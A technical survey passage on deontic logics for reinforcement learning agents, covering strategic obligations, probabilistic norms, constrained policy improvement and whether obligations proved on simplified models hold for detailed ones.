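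Reinforcement learning agents follow a policy rather than make a single choice, and this affects their obligations. Suppose an agent can choose an option worth 7.5 or one that leads to a second choice, between an option worth 10, on which A is true, and one worth 6.8, on which A is false. The agent ought to take the second route, but its first step doesn't guarantee A, because it could still choose badly later. It therefore has no obligation at that moment to see to A. But its best policy does guarantee A, so it has what the paper calls a strategic obligation to see to A.

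To check strategic obligations, the software computes the best policy, deletes all other actions and passes the result to a probabilistic model checker. If several policies are equally good, it checks only one. This can produce a false positive, since the definition requires all the best policies to guarantee A. According to the paper, the algorithm could check them all.

The content of an obligation can include a probability. In one example, a drone carries hazardous biological material to a hospital in high winds, and each move has a 70% chance of success. The drone ought to avoid a playground with a probability of at least 0.75. Its fastest policy scored about 142 but violated the norm. A search that optimized for the norm when the probability was too low, and for reward otherwise, found policies that scored almost 120 with the probability close to 0.75. Raising the probability close to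 1 reduced the score to just under 110.

### Improving a policy within a norm

Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, look for the policy with the highest reward among those that satisfy a norm such as "reach the goal without entering a hazard, with a probability of at least 0.85". They start from a policy that satisfies the norm and go through the states one by one:

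1. Compute the probability of success from every state under the current policy.
2. For the state in question, keep only the actions that leave its probability of success at or above the threshold.
3. Among these, find the action with the highest expected reward, and switch to it if this is an improvement.
4. Stop when a full pass through the states changes nothing.

They state a theorem that the method ends at a local optimum, a policy that satisfies the norm and that no permitted change at a single state can improve. A much better policy may exist if reaching it requires changing the policy at two states at once. In a four-state example, the method found the best policy, worth 71.05. In a six-state grid, it stopped at a policy worth 26.03, although the best policy that satisfied the norm was worth 78.71.

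Occasional random switches help the search escape. They worked best on the grid when the algorithm made between 10% and 40% of its choices at random. With more randomness, the policy often failed to settle. On a harder norm for the same grid, the best setting found the global optimum in 42 of 100 runs. With any amount of randomness, the algorithm eventually visits the best policy, but Makarova and Abbas concede that this is little more than brute force.

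The proof also relies on the claim that every switch preserves compliance, which is not always true. Suppose the norm requires success with a probability of at least 0.5. From the start, the agent reaches a state s half the time and otherwise fails. It always succeeds from s, so its policy exactly meets the threshold. If another action at s yields more reward but succeeds only half the time, switching to it passes the test at s, since 0.5 meets the threshold, but lowers the probability of success from the start to 0.25. The algorithm would have to recompute the probability of success from the start before accepting each switch.

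### Who checks the values?

Errors in a value function carry over to the duties derived from it. When Shea-Blymyer and Abbas changed the weights in the highway example, the car lost its duty to avoid a collision and gained permission to drive aggressively, although its physical abilities stayed the same. The checker would have reported the same duties if the new weights had been a typing error. Wrong probabilities cause the same problem when duties are derived from expected values. In the logic of Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, the anaesthetist with the faulty chart ought, given her beliefs, to give the injection that kills her patient.

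The later papers respond by separating the agent's mission from its norms. Makarova and Abbas describe a home-care robot that is rewarded for reminding a woman to take her medication, helping her shower and making her breakfast, all as quickly as possible. But people expect breakfast to come after the shower on most days and medication to come after breakfast except on fasting days, and she may linger over her coffee. Makarova and Abbas think a reward that balances all this would have many pitfalls, so they leave the reward unchanged and write the expectations as logical constraints.

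This makes the norms easier to inspect. Anyone can see that a threshold of 0.75 accepts a risk of up to one in four that the drone flies over the playground, and can object to that risk. The formula can still be wrong, but a mistake in the mission's reward no longer changes what the norm requires.

The separation has a theoretical drawback, which Makarova and Abbas acknowledge. In their logic, a norm is supposed to hold because it follows from maximising a second, moral reward, but nobody writes that reward down. To write it down, an engineer would need to know which histories are morally best, and working that out would require a logical statement of the norm. The moral reward then seems unnecessary, although the founding idea of these logics is that obligations come from values. Lyon and van Berkel reach a similar conclusion with a different argument, showing that one can rewrite the models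 for Horty's logic without numerical values and keep the same logic.

### What carries over from a simplified model

An obligation compares choices, so the preservation theorem for universal properties doesn't cover it. The derivation below starts from the definitions above and is not a published result. As before, M is the detailed model and N is the abstraction. A is a condition on single runs.

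Suppose that N only adds outcomes. All agents have the same choices in N as in M, every real outcome keeps its value and labels, and some choices gain spurious outcomes. Suppose also that no two of the agent's choices tie in M, where a tie means that each is at least as good as the other whatever the other agents do. An obligation proved on N then holds on M:

1. If one choice dominates another in N, all its outcomes there are at least as good, and these include all the real ones. So it is at least as good in M too and, because there are no ties, it dominates the other in M.
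2. A choice that is optimal in M is therefore also optimal in N, since anything that dominated it in N would dominate it in M.
3. Every optimal choice in N guarantees A on all its outcomes in N, which include its outcomes in M. So every optimal choice in M guarantees A.

The result works in only one direction, because spurious outcomes can hide a real obligation, either by making a bad choice look like it might be good or by adding an outcome where A is false to the best choice.

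Each of the assumptions matters. In the following examples, the robot is the only agent, and the third compares expected values.

| What N changes | Values in M | Values in N | Duty in M | Duty in N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of two tied choices gains an outcome | Hall route 3, kitchen route 3 | Hall route 3 or 4, kitchen route 3 | None about the kitchen | Stay out of the kitchen |
| A choice appears that the robot lacks | Call the nurse 5, wait 3 | Call the nurse 5, wait 3, lift the resident 9 | Call the nurse | Do not call the nurse |
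| Probabilities shift | Corridor 9, through the bedroom 6 | Corridor 5, through the bedroom 6 | Stay out of the bedroom | Go through the bedroom |

In M both routes are optimal, so the robot may use either. N contains a spurious run on which the hall route is worth 4. The hall route therefore dominates in N, because it is never worse and sometimes better. As a result, the robot has a duty in N that it doesn't have in M. The algorithm of Shea-Blymyer and Abbas avoids this error by discarding an action only if another action's lowest value is strictly higher. The hall route's lowest value is 3, no higher than the other route's value, so the algorithm keeps both. With this test, a proof on N also holds for M even if choices tie. The values computed on N need not be exact, as long as each action's computed range contains its true range.

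The resident has fallen, and this robot has no lifting arm. N merges the robot's state with one in which the arm is attached, so lifting her appears among its choices. Lifting has the highest value and involves no call, so N turns the duty to call into a duty not to call. No method of comparing values can prevent this, because the comparison includes an action the robot cannot take. The engineer has to check that every choice in N is available in all the merged states.

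Success is worth 10 and failure 0. The corridor is always clear when the robot arrives, and from a clear corridor it succeeds with probability 0.9, so the corridor is worth 9. N merges this state with a cluttered corridor, from which the robot would succeed with probability 0.1, and uses the average, 0.5, which lowers the corridor's value to 5. The alternative is worth 6, so the duty reverses even though the possible outcomes are the same in both models. If the engineer instead keeps the whole range of probabilities from 0.1 to 0.9, the corridor is worth between 1 and 9. This range includes 6, so neither duty follows from N, and the engineer has to separate the two states again.

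The largest test in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* used a simplified model of this riskier kind. The task is to balance a pole on a moving cart, where positions and speeds vary continuously. The model reduced this to a table of 50,000 states with 15 actions each, compiled from recorded attempts. Checking an obligation took 20 to 25 seconds. But the table's probabilities are estimated from a finite set of recordings, and the method does not bound their error, so an obligation that holds in the table may not hold for the cart. To show that it does, an engineer would need to show that the best action's lead in the table is larger than any error the estimates could cause.
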